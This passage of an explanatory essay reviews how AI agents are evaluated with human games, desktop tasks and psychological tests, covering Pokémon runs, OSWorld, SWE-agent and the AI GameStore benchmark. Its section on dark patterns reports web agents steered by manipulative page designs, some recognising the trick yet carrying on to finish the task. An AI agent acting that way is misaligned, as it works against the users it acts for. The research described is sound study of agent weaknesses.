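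Comparisons are more informative when the harness stays the same. Zhang later raced two models that way through *Pokémon Crystal*. By the time Gemini 3 Pro had won all 16 badges and beaten the game's hidden final opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four badges, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports. Each model had only one run, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck.

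### Did Gemini panic?

The *Gemini 2.5* report has a short passage on "Agent Panic". When the team's health was low or its moves were running out, Gemini repeatedly wrote in its thoughts that it must heal the team or get out of the cave. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse, and for whole stretches it stopped using the helper that planned its routes. This happened often enough that people watching the stream began to point it out.

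The report says, with some care, that such situations cause the model to "simulate 'panic'". Press coverage was less careful, and PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* compared Gemini's behaviour with the sweaty palms of a child whose creature is about to faint. The comparison is easy to make because frightened people also fixate on the danger, repeat themselves and forget useful tools.

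But nobody published a count of how often Gemini skipped the helper when its team was healthy. A team's health tends to run low deep inside a cave, after many fights and far from a Pokémon Center, where the route is hard and any player looks worse. Some of the behaviour may also have been sensible, because a player loses half their money if the whole team faints, and a player who plans to leave by an escape rope doesn't need a route.

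Repetition could also explain it. The report says elsewhere that once Gemini's history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. The report also describes "context poisoning", in which a false belief enters the goals and summaries and takes a long time to remove. Low health lasts for many turns, so reminders to heal could similarly fill the history and keep the model from using the route planner. If so, an equally persistent reminder to buy supplies would do as much harm.

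Or Gemini may have been imitating what people write. Its training text presumably includes many players' accounts of narrow escapes, in which people make hasty decisions. After writing a few anxious sentences, a model that continues text plausibly might choose the hasty sort of action that usually follows them.

Gemini sometimes let all its Pokémon faint on purpose so that the game would return it to a Pokémon Center, which fits poorly with fear for the team. The report attributes this tactic to context poisoning as well.

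An experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would save the game at a point where Gemini's team had low health, Gemini had stopped using the route planner, and walking was the only way out. The researcher would then change the team's health or the model's history and see whether the model called the planner next. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change | Low health itself disrupts play | The place is hard | Repetition | Imitation of frightened writing |
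|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full health, history cleared | Calls it | Doesn't | Calls it | Calls it |
| Low health, history cleared | Doesn't | Doesn't | Calls it | Doesn't |
| Low health, same reminders in flat wording | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't | Calls it |

For the last row, the model would also have to keep its new thoughts flat in tone. Every condition would need many repetitions because the model's choices vary. More than one explanation could be partly right. The pattern in the first column would most support the comparison with panic, because it would mean that danger changes how the model plays regardless of what it has written. Even then, it would show only a state that works somewhat like alarm. Neither the stream nor this experiment could show whether Gemini feels anything.

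### Agents at a desktop

Office software relies on human habits as much as games do. Icons look like folders and printers, menus hide rarely used commands, and programs warn users before deleting a file. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and email. One task is to update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of receipts. The agent uses the mouse and keyboard, and a script then checks whether the files and settings are correct.

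When the benchmark appeared, the best model completed 12.2 per cent of the tasks and people completed 72.4 per cent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75 per cent for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version, slightly above the human figure. The people were computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks and often didn't know the programs, so daily users would presumably do better. Such benchmarks also contain faulty tasks and checks. Still, an agent that completes three-quarters of the tasks can clearly operate software made for people, though the score doesn't show whether it responds to the design as people do.

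### Pages designed to mislead people

Dark patterns are designs that work against the user, such as an insurance box that is already ticked, a "decline" button in pale grey, or a countdown on an offer that doesn't expire. They exploit known human weaknesses, so they are a natural way to test whether agents share those weaknesses.

Agents fall for dark patterns. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six web agents on sites built for the study. When a site contained a single dark pattern, the agents fell for it 41 per cent of the time on average. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used 700 tasks, 600 generated and 100 taken from real websites. The dark patterns steered leading agents to the unwanted result in over 70 per cent of tasks, compared with an average of 31 per cent for people.

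Shopping sites use gentler cues, such as a badge or a place near the top of the page. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. All the models favoured the top row, but their preferred column varied. A recommendation badge made them more likely to choose a product, and a "sponsored" label made them less likely to.

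An agent can leave a pre-ticked insurance box ticked without sharing people's mental shortcuts. The script from the key-and-door example would do the same, because it only replays recorded actions. An agent may also read the box correctly and leave it alone because its instructions don't mention insurance. People more often miss the box or are in a hurry. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 types of dark pattern and found a similar difference. Agents sometimes recognised the trick but carried on because they put finishing the task first, whereas people fell for it through habit and mental shortcuts.

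Training could explain how agents respond to the badges. Reviews and shopping guides treat a recommendation as a reason to buy and an advertisement as a reason for caution, and a model could learn both attitudes from text without having any human weakness. Following a badge can also be reasonable, since it may indicate quality.

The results in *DECEPTICON* also give some reason to doubt a shared cause. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible. If agents were caught through haste or inattention, more reasoning should have protected them. The position effect allows a more direct test. Many agents receive the page as both text and a picture, so a researcher could change the order of the products in the text but not in the picture. If the agent's choices followed the text, its preference for the top row would have little to do with how people look at a page.

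### Interfaces built for agents

If interfaces designed for people don't suit agents, agents should improve when someone redesigns the interface for them. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SWE-agent*, using an agent that ran on GPT-4 Turbo to fix reported faults in real software. The agent fixed 11 per cent of 300 faults with an ordinary command line and 18 per cent with commands designed for it.

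The new commands were simple. One showed 100 lines of a file at a time. Showing only 30 lines reduced the success rate to 14.3 per cent, and showing the whole file reduced it to 12.7 per cent, presumably because the agent missed the important lines among the rest. Another edited the file and rejected any change that broke the rules of the programming language. Without that check, the rate was 15 per cent.

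The search command is the most telling case. In a program made for people, a search usually jumps to the first match, and the user presses a key for the next. This design relies on people skimming and stopping when bored. With this kind of search, the agent tended to go through every match, filling its history with text it didn't need. It fixed 12 per cent of the faults, compared with 15.7 per cent when it had no special search command. It did best with a search that returned a short list of all the files with matches.

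Having to click through pages can also hold an agent back. Many websites have a programming interface, through which software can request data or make changes without opening a page. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) compared ways of doing the same tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. An agent that could only browse completed 14.8 per cent of the tasks, while one that could also use the programming interfaces completed 38.9 per cent. Newer models click much better than the ones tested, so the gap may well have narrowed.

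Gains like these mean that an agent can score poorly in human software because it has trouble with the software more than with the task. The same is true of the early *Pokémon* runs and the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. These gains also make a good score harder to interpret. An agent that books a flight by sending a request directly to the airline's computer has shown that it can book flights, but it hasn't had to use the airline's website.

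Human design can also help an agent. SWE-agent's commands have names such as "open", "edit" and "search", and the agent can still use the ordinary command line. Language models are trained on many examples of people using such words for these purposes. Replacing the names with random strings would show how much the agent's success depends on them, as it did for planning problems in Blocksworld.

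## The dispute over human games and human tests as measures of intelligence

SWE-agent fixed more faults when its designers changed its commands without changing the model, so its score never measured the model alone. Psychologists discuss a similar problem in testing people as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality, or construct, that its users say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities that nobody can observe directly, proposing that each be placed in a network of predictions about things people can observe. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example that people with diagnosed depression should score high on a test of negative emotion. Such a prediction supports a test best when it would be very unlikely to come true if the theory were wrong.

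The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A score can therefore support a claim about playing *Breakout* without supporting a claim about planning.

### Testing the claim that an agent plays at human level

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several parts of construct validity, four of which apply directly to the claim that an agent plays games at human level.

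A test should cover all the important aspects of the quality it measures, a requirement called content validity. For games, this means covering the kinds of game that people play. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 freely available models on 5,734 games by independent developers. On the larger of its two source sites, 27 per cent of runs in simulation games made at least partial progress, compared with under 10 per cent in adventure games. A model's average therefore depends heavily on the mix of games.

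Scores should also agree with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity). Two sets of games that both measure playing ability should rank agents alike. When Varghese and colleagues ranked models on 50 games drawn at random, the ranking typically correlated with the full ranking at 0.85, but the same model came first in both only about half the time. Close rivals can also have quite different strengths, so playing games well may involve several abilities. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won 54 of 68 games against GPT-5.6 Sol in checkers and three other board games, but won none of their eight chess games and lost at poker by 118 to 82.

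A test score should not depend on qualities the test isn't meant to measure, a requirement called discriminant validity. A game score lacks discriminant validity if it rises because the model has read a walkthrough or because the harness pauses the game while the model computes its next move.

Finally, a score should predict performance elsewhere (predictive validity). If someone plays a new board game fairly well on the first evening, we expect them to play it better on the tenth. Epoch AI had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex game that can take people dozens of playthroughs to master, 10 or 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told to do as well as possible in the final fifth of the playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed almost no improvement and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. A person and a model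 with the same score on a first attempt may therefore perform very differently after practice.

### The case for human games

*AI GameStore* presents the most ambitious argument that games can measure intelligence. It concerns every game that people could invent and enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. The argument has roughly three steps:

1. People design and pass on games that exercise the skills their world demands.
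2. Taken together, the games that people could invent and enjoy therefore demand nearly every human cognitive skill.
3. A system that learns and plays all of them as well as people do, with the same experience and time, has human-like general intelligence.

The claim about why people design games has some support. Young animals of many species play, and the paper cites research linking playing games to better attention and spatial reasoning. But publishers of commercial games mainly want people to keep playing, and a game can spread because it is soothing or easy to start. Children also take on arbitrary goals that prepare them for nothing in particular. The argument can still hold, because it doesn't matter why people invented a game if it exercises a useful skill.

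The claim that games cover nearly every skill is harder to support. Games are meant to be enjoyable, so they leave out much of what people have to do. Few people would choose a game about checking invoices for eight hours, although many jobs need that kind of attention. No game lasts as long as raising a child or keeping a promise for ten years. Games plausibly cover most kinds of short-term problem-solving, which is a large part of intelligence but not all of it.

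The last step would be false without the words "all" and "same experience". *AtariBench* (2026) compared general models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with agents that had each trained on a single Atari game. The specialized agents ranked first on 14 of 16 games, but nobody considers them generally intelligent. With both conditions, the step is quite persuasive, because a system that could learn any human game in the time a human takes would have to be extremely flexible.

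Researchers cannot exactly match a model's prior experience to a person's, because a model may have read more about games than a person could in a lifetime, and a person has spent decades watching things fall and roll. They also cannot test every game, so the quality of the sample matters a great deal.

### One hundred rebuilt games

For its first sample, *AI GameStore* collected about 7,500 titles from the charts of Apple's App Store and from Steam, a computer game store. It kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected games that could be played in a few minutes, needed only simple code and required no special knowledge from players. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote new versions of 100 games from their descriptions, and the researchers played each version and asked for corrections.

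The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games once, for two minutes per game. Seven models played every game three times. Because the models were too slow to play in real time, the harness paused the game after every second while the model chose its key presses for the next second. Two minutes of play often took a model 20 minutes or more.

In February 2026 the researchers reported that the best model had reached only 8.5 per cent of the human median (an appendix gives 8.3). They set the human median in each game to 100, limited every score to between 1 and 10,000, and took the geometric mean, which for 100 games is the hundredth root of all the scores multiplied together. Very low scores pull this kind of average down sharply. The models scored almost nothing in 30 to 40 per cent of the games and mostly between 10 and 30 per cent of the human level in the others.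 A hypothetical player that scored 25 in 65 games and 1 in the other 35 would have a geometric mean of 8.1, but an ordinary average of 16.6. If the researchers had allowed scores as low as 0.1, the same player's geometric mean could have fallen to 3.6. The models were clearly far behind people, but the exact figure depends partly on the choice of 1 as the minimum.

Unlike the Atari scale, the formula also doesn't subtract the score that random play would get. An idle player would therefore score above zero in a game that gives points for staying alive.

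Using a language model to rebuild the games could have changed them. As a check, 25 people played ten of the new versions and then watched clips of the originals and of unrelated games. They rated the originals' rules as 86 per cent similar to those of the new versions, compared with 17 per cent for the unrelated games. The new versions evidently kept the main rules but may have lost some of the appeal, since players rated them only 52 out of 100 for fun. That matters because the argument for human games is about games that people enjoy.

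The pausing harness helps models by giving them time to think, but it also makes them commit to a second of key presses without seeing the results. This restriction doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, since the models scored about the same on games that need little timing, such as puzzles, as they did on the full set.

The choice of short, casual games is a more serious limitation. The researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of seven abilities. The main demand was timing and coordination in 39 games, visual processing in 17, planning in 4, social reasoning in 1 and memory in none. Memory's average rating was 0.2. The researchers name memory as one of the models' worst weaknesses, but very few of their games test it.

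They also compared the seven models' rankings with established benchmarks. The ranking on games that need planning correlated with results on Blocksworld at 0.82, and the correlations for five other abilities ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. This is some evidence of convergent validity, though with only seven models the two lowest correlations could easily be due to chance. The correlations do little to show whether the games separate one ability from another. The overall ranking correlated at 0.94 with a general index of model quality, higher than any of the six specific correlations, so the games may mostly have measured general quality.

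### How later models did

Newer models with better harnesses have done much better on human games.

| Games | Model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from *AI GameStore* | Best of seven in the first study | 8.5 | 100 (median) |
| The 10 public ones among them | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 12.5 | 100 (median) |
| The same 10 | GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA | Over 100 | 100 (median) |
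| 50 web games from PlayerBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7 | 69.4 (mean) |

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for models that can read images. The harness stores every image the game has shown and lets the model retrieve any of them and enlarge parts of it. It contains no solutions to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better with this harness than with a minimal one, so low scores in earlier studies may have been partly due to limits on what the models could see and remember.

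Ten games is a small sample, and the games had been public for months. But they do not seem unusually easy. On average, they require more planning than the full set, and the earlier models did about as badly on the ten as on the full set.

*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 568 existing web games and kept 50 for PlayerBench. PlayerBench scores are percentages of progress through a task, not of a human median. Fifteen people new to the games finished 52 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol finished 39 per cent. The people played in real time, while the games paused for the model.

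Human baselines vary widely too. Han and colleagues also report that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a human novice on 34 browser games. The games and the baseline come from *GameWorld* (2026), which reports that the novice was one postgraduate student in computer science.

By late 2026, leading models could play simple, unfamiliar games about as well as first-time human players, as long as the game paused while they chose their moves. Neither study of the newer models included the strongest ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between models and people that *AI GameStore* found in February has mostly closed for this kind of game, but nobody has run an equally broad comparison on games that take people weeks.

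### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a very different standard in 2007. They defined an agent's intelligence as its performance across every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all such environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments get more weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

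Nothing in this formula refers to people. *AI GameStore* in effect replaces the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ with the probability that people would create a game and spread it, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose that 99 per cent of the weight in Legg and Hutter's measure falls on environments that nobody would build for fun. Agent A earns 0.9 in human games and 0.1 elsewhere, while agent B earns 0.1 in human games and 0.9 elsewhere. Legg and Hutter's measure gives A about 0.11 and B about 0.89. A measure that counted only human games would give A 0.9 and B 0.1.

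Whether the human weighting is a flaw depends on the claim. It is appropriate for testing whether an agent has human-like intelligence or would cope in a world that people have arranged. Kitchens and offices contain designer structure too, such as handles placed where people expect them. But for a claim about intelligence in general, the weighting is a flaw because it favours agents that share human expectations. Human games are also a poor guide to how an agent would handle problems that nobody has arranged for a solver, such as finding out how a new disease spreads.

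Legg and Hutter's measure still depends partly on human choices, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A language with a one-word command for *Pong* would give *Pong* an enormous weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simple explanations of behaviour has the same weakness. No general method can calculate $K(\mu)$, so anyone who used the measure would have to approximate it with a sample of environments.

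Leaving the choice of games to a machine introduces other biases. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent 1,000 two-player games, of which only 126 passed automatic checks. They scored language models by how often they beat agents trained on those games, without using human scores. Reasoning models of the time won 31 to 36 per cent of their matches. After the checks, the share of games about choosing numbers rose from 20 to 37 per cent, probably because they were the easiest to program correctly, while the share of combat games fell from 31 to 9 per cent. The final set therefore depended on what a language model could invent and implement, which is no better a basis for representing general intelligence than what people enjoy.

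### Human tests given to machines

Researchers give machines many human tests besides games, including school exams, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop treating the results as measurements of human traits. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

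Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. They try out questions on a sample of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and check that each answer reflects the trait. A simple model of the answer to question $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\, \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the person's true level of the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\alpha_i$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. To compare two groups, researchers need measurement invariance, which means that people with the same $\xi$ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. If $\lambda_i$ is large for people and close to zero for language models, the same score means different things.

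Average scores can hide a program's tendency to agree with every statement. Personality questionnaires usually include reversed questions, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am reserved" lowers it. If a program answers 4 out of 5 to everything, its answers count as 4 on the ordinary questions and 2 on the reversed ones, which average to 3 when there are equal numbers of each. In one reference sample, the human averages for the five main traits were between 2.89 and 3.66, so the program would seem to have an ordinary personality. Sühr and colleagues point out that some language models do answer this way.

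The same problem can arise in games. A person's score in a box-pushing puzzle depends largely on how far ahead they can plan. If a harness lets a model run a search program, the model's score may hardly depend on its own planning. But the objection applies only to claims about traits, and a statement such as "GPT-6.1 Sol finished 39 per cent of these tasks" is true whatever traits the model has.

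Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which set out the idea behind ARC-AGI-3, adds that developers can see the kinds of question in human intelligence tests, work out the solutions themselves and write them into a program.

Tests written for language models have many of the same weaknesses. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

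Bean and colleagues also show how exams can contain structure that their designers put there. In a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend separate tests for the skills a task requires besides the one being measured. For a game, a researcher could check that the model can tell what is on the screen before attributing its losses to bad planning.

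### Scores that agents do not earn

A benchmark can also give an agent credit for a task it didn't do. Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a test on which an agent that did nothing still scored. This can happen when the right response to some requests is to refuse them. If the program that grades the agent only checks that the database is unchanged, a sensible refusal and no response get the same score. Running a do-nothing agent first takes little effort and would expose this kind of flaw.

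Games that software has built or adapted need similar checks. Jiang and colleagues asked an ordinary coding agent to turn 20 web games into 145 tasks with automatic scoring, and it got 120 wrong. Their own system, in which other agents played each game and reported faults, still got 40 wrong with the same underlying model. In one game the measure of progress stuck at 0.9, so nobody could have finished. A better model got 94 per cent of the tasks right. People checked all the tasks in PlayerBench itself and found no errors.

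Lenient scoring can make weak play look better than it is. In *PlaySuite*, a model watches a video of each run and rates it from 0 to 4. A run gets 1 if the player visibly controls something on at least two occasions. The best average on the larger site was 1.02, about what an agent would get if it only moved a character around in every game.

### Scales that predict new results

Critics of human tests mostly object that a score from one population needn't mean the same in another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) offer a way round this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They rate the tasks instead of comparing the agent with a population. Each task gets a level for each ability it demands, and an agent's ability is the level up to which it usually succeeds. A simple version for one ability is

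$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-d)}}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's ability, $d$ is the level the task demands, and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. With $a = 3$ and $k = 2$, the agent should succeed at 88 per cent of tasks at level 2 and 12 per cent at level 4. A researcher can check this prediction on tasks the agent has never seen, which directly tests predictive validity.

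*AI GameStore* adapted these scales for its ratings. Dodging a slow projectile is level 1 for planning, a medium-difficulty sudoku is level 3, and a grand strategy game is level 5. Three raters agreed well overall, but much less on some abilities. With only 100 games, the researchers could not reliably predict the models' scores from the full set of ratings, so the method has not yet been shown to work on games.

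The ratings may also describe what a task demands of a person. The agents that watched the opponent's paddle in *Pong* didn't need to track the ball, though people would say the game requires it. If those agents failed a new task at the same level, we would at least see that the prediction was wrong.

There is some evidence that performance on game-like tasks predicts performance elsewhere. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models questions about simple puzzles and about real photographs and videos that required similar reasoning. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.935. But the models ranged from very small to very large, which makes a high correlation easy to get. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on all four kinds of puzzle but lost to it on three of the four kinds of real-world question. The models also answered questions rather than playing games, so the study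 did not test how well they act over many turns.

### The argument that machines are already there

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, based on the breadth of what language models can do, including olympiad mathematics. Their article appeared in the same month as the 8.5 per cent result.

The two don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can be highly intelligent and hopeless at video games. But a student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly learn to sort coloured water into tubes within two minutes, whereas GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour water into tubes where the rules didn't allow it. In early 2026, therefore, success at difficult mathematics did not support the same network of predictions, in Cronbach and Meehl's sense, about a model as it does about a student, which is what Sühr and colleagues warn about.

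A defender of Chen and colleagues has two good replies. First, human-level intelligence needn't have a human profile of abilities, and failing at a water puzzle doesn't undo the evidence from a difficult proof. Second, the failure may have been one of performance rather than competence, which the later success of GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA makes more plausible. The first reply has a drawback, because the more uneven the profile, the less "human-level" helps predict what the system will do next. People mostly want to know that when they ask whether something is intelligent.

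### What would count against each side

Supporters of human games would have to weaken their claim if a system learned new games as quickly as people do but could not handle ordinary work that needs the same skills, or if its rank on one large sample of games did not predict its rank on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's score above the human median on ten games is an early test of whether they are sincere about using games as a measure. They can fairly say that ten casual games are too few, but they should say in advance how many games, and of what kind, would be enough.

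Some sceptics have already set such a standard. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that the game researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues propose having one model play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* describes a related goal, learning a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. The requirement to start without relevant experience will be hard to enforce for models that have read much of the internet, and a sceptic could use it to dismiss almost any success.

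Sühr and colleagues ask for evidence that a test works the same way for models as for people. If answers to the same questions depended on the same trait to the same degree in both groups, and the scores predicted the same things about behaviour, their main objection would no longer apply. They admit that this requires deciding what counts as a representative sample of language models, and thousands of the available models descend from a handful of originals.

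It is least clear what would count against Chen and colleagues, because they argue from breadth, and no single failure would refute that argument. A fair candidate would be a task that nearly everybody can do but the strongest models can't, even with a harness that lets them see and remember properly. Casual games looked like such a case in February 2026 but no longer do. Improving at a long game through repeated play is now a better candidate. A researcher could test it by giving newer models VISTA's kind of memory and having them play another 30 games of *Earthborne Rangers*.
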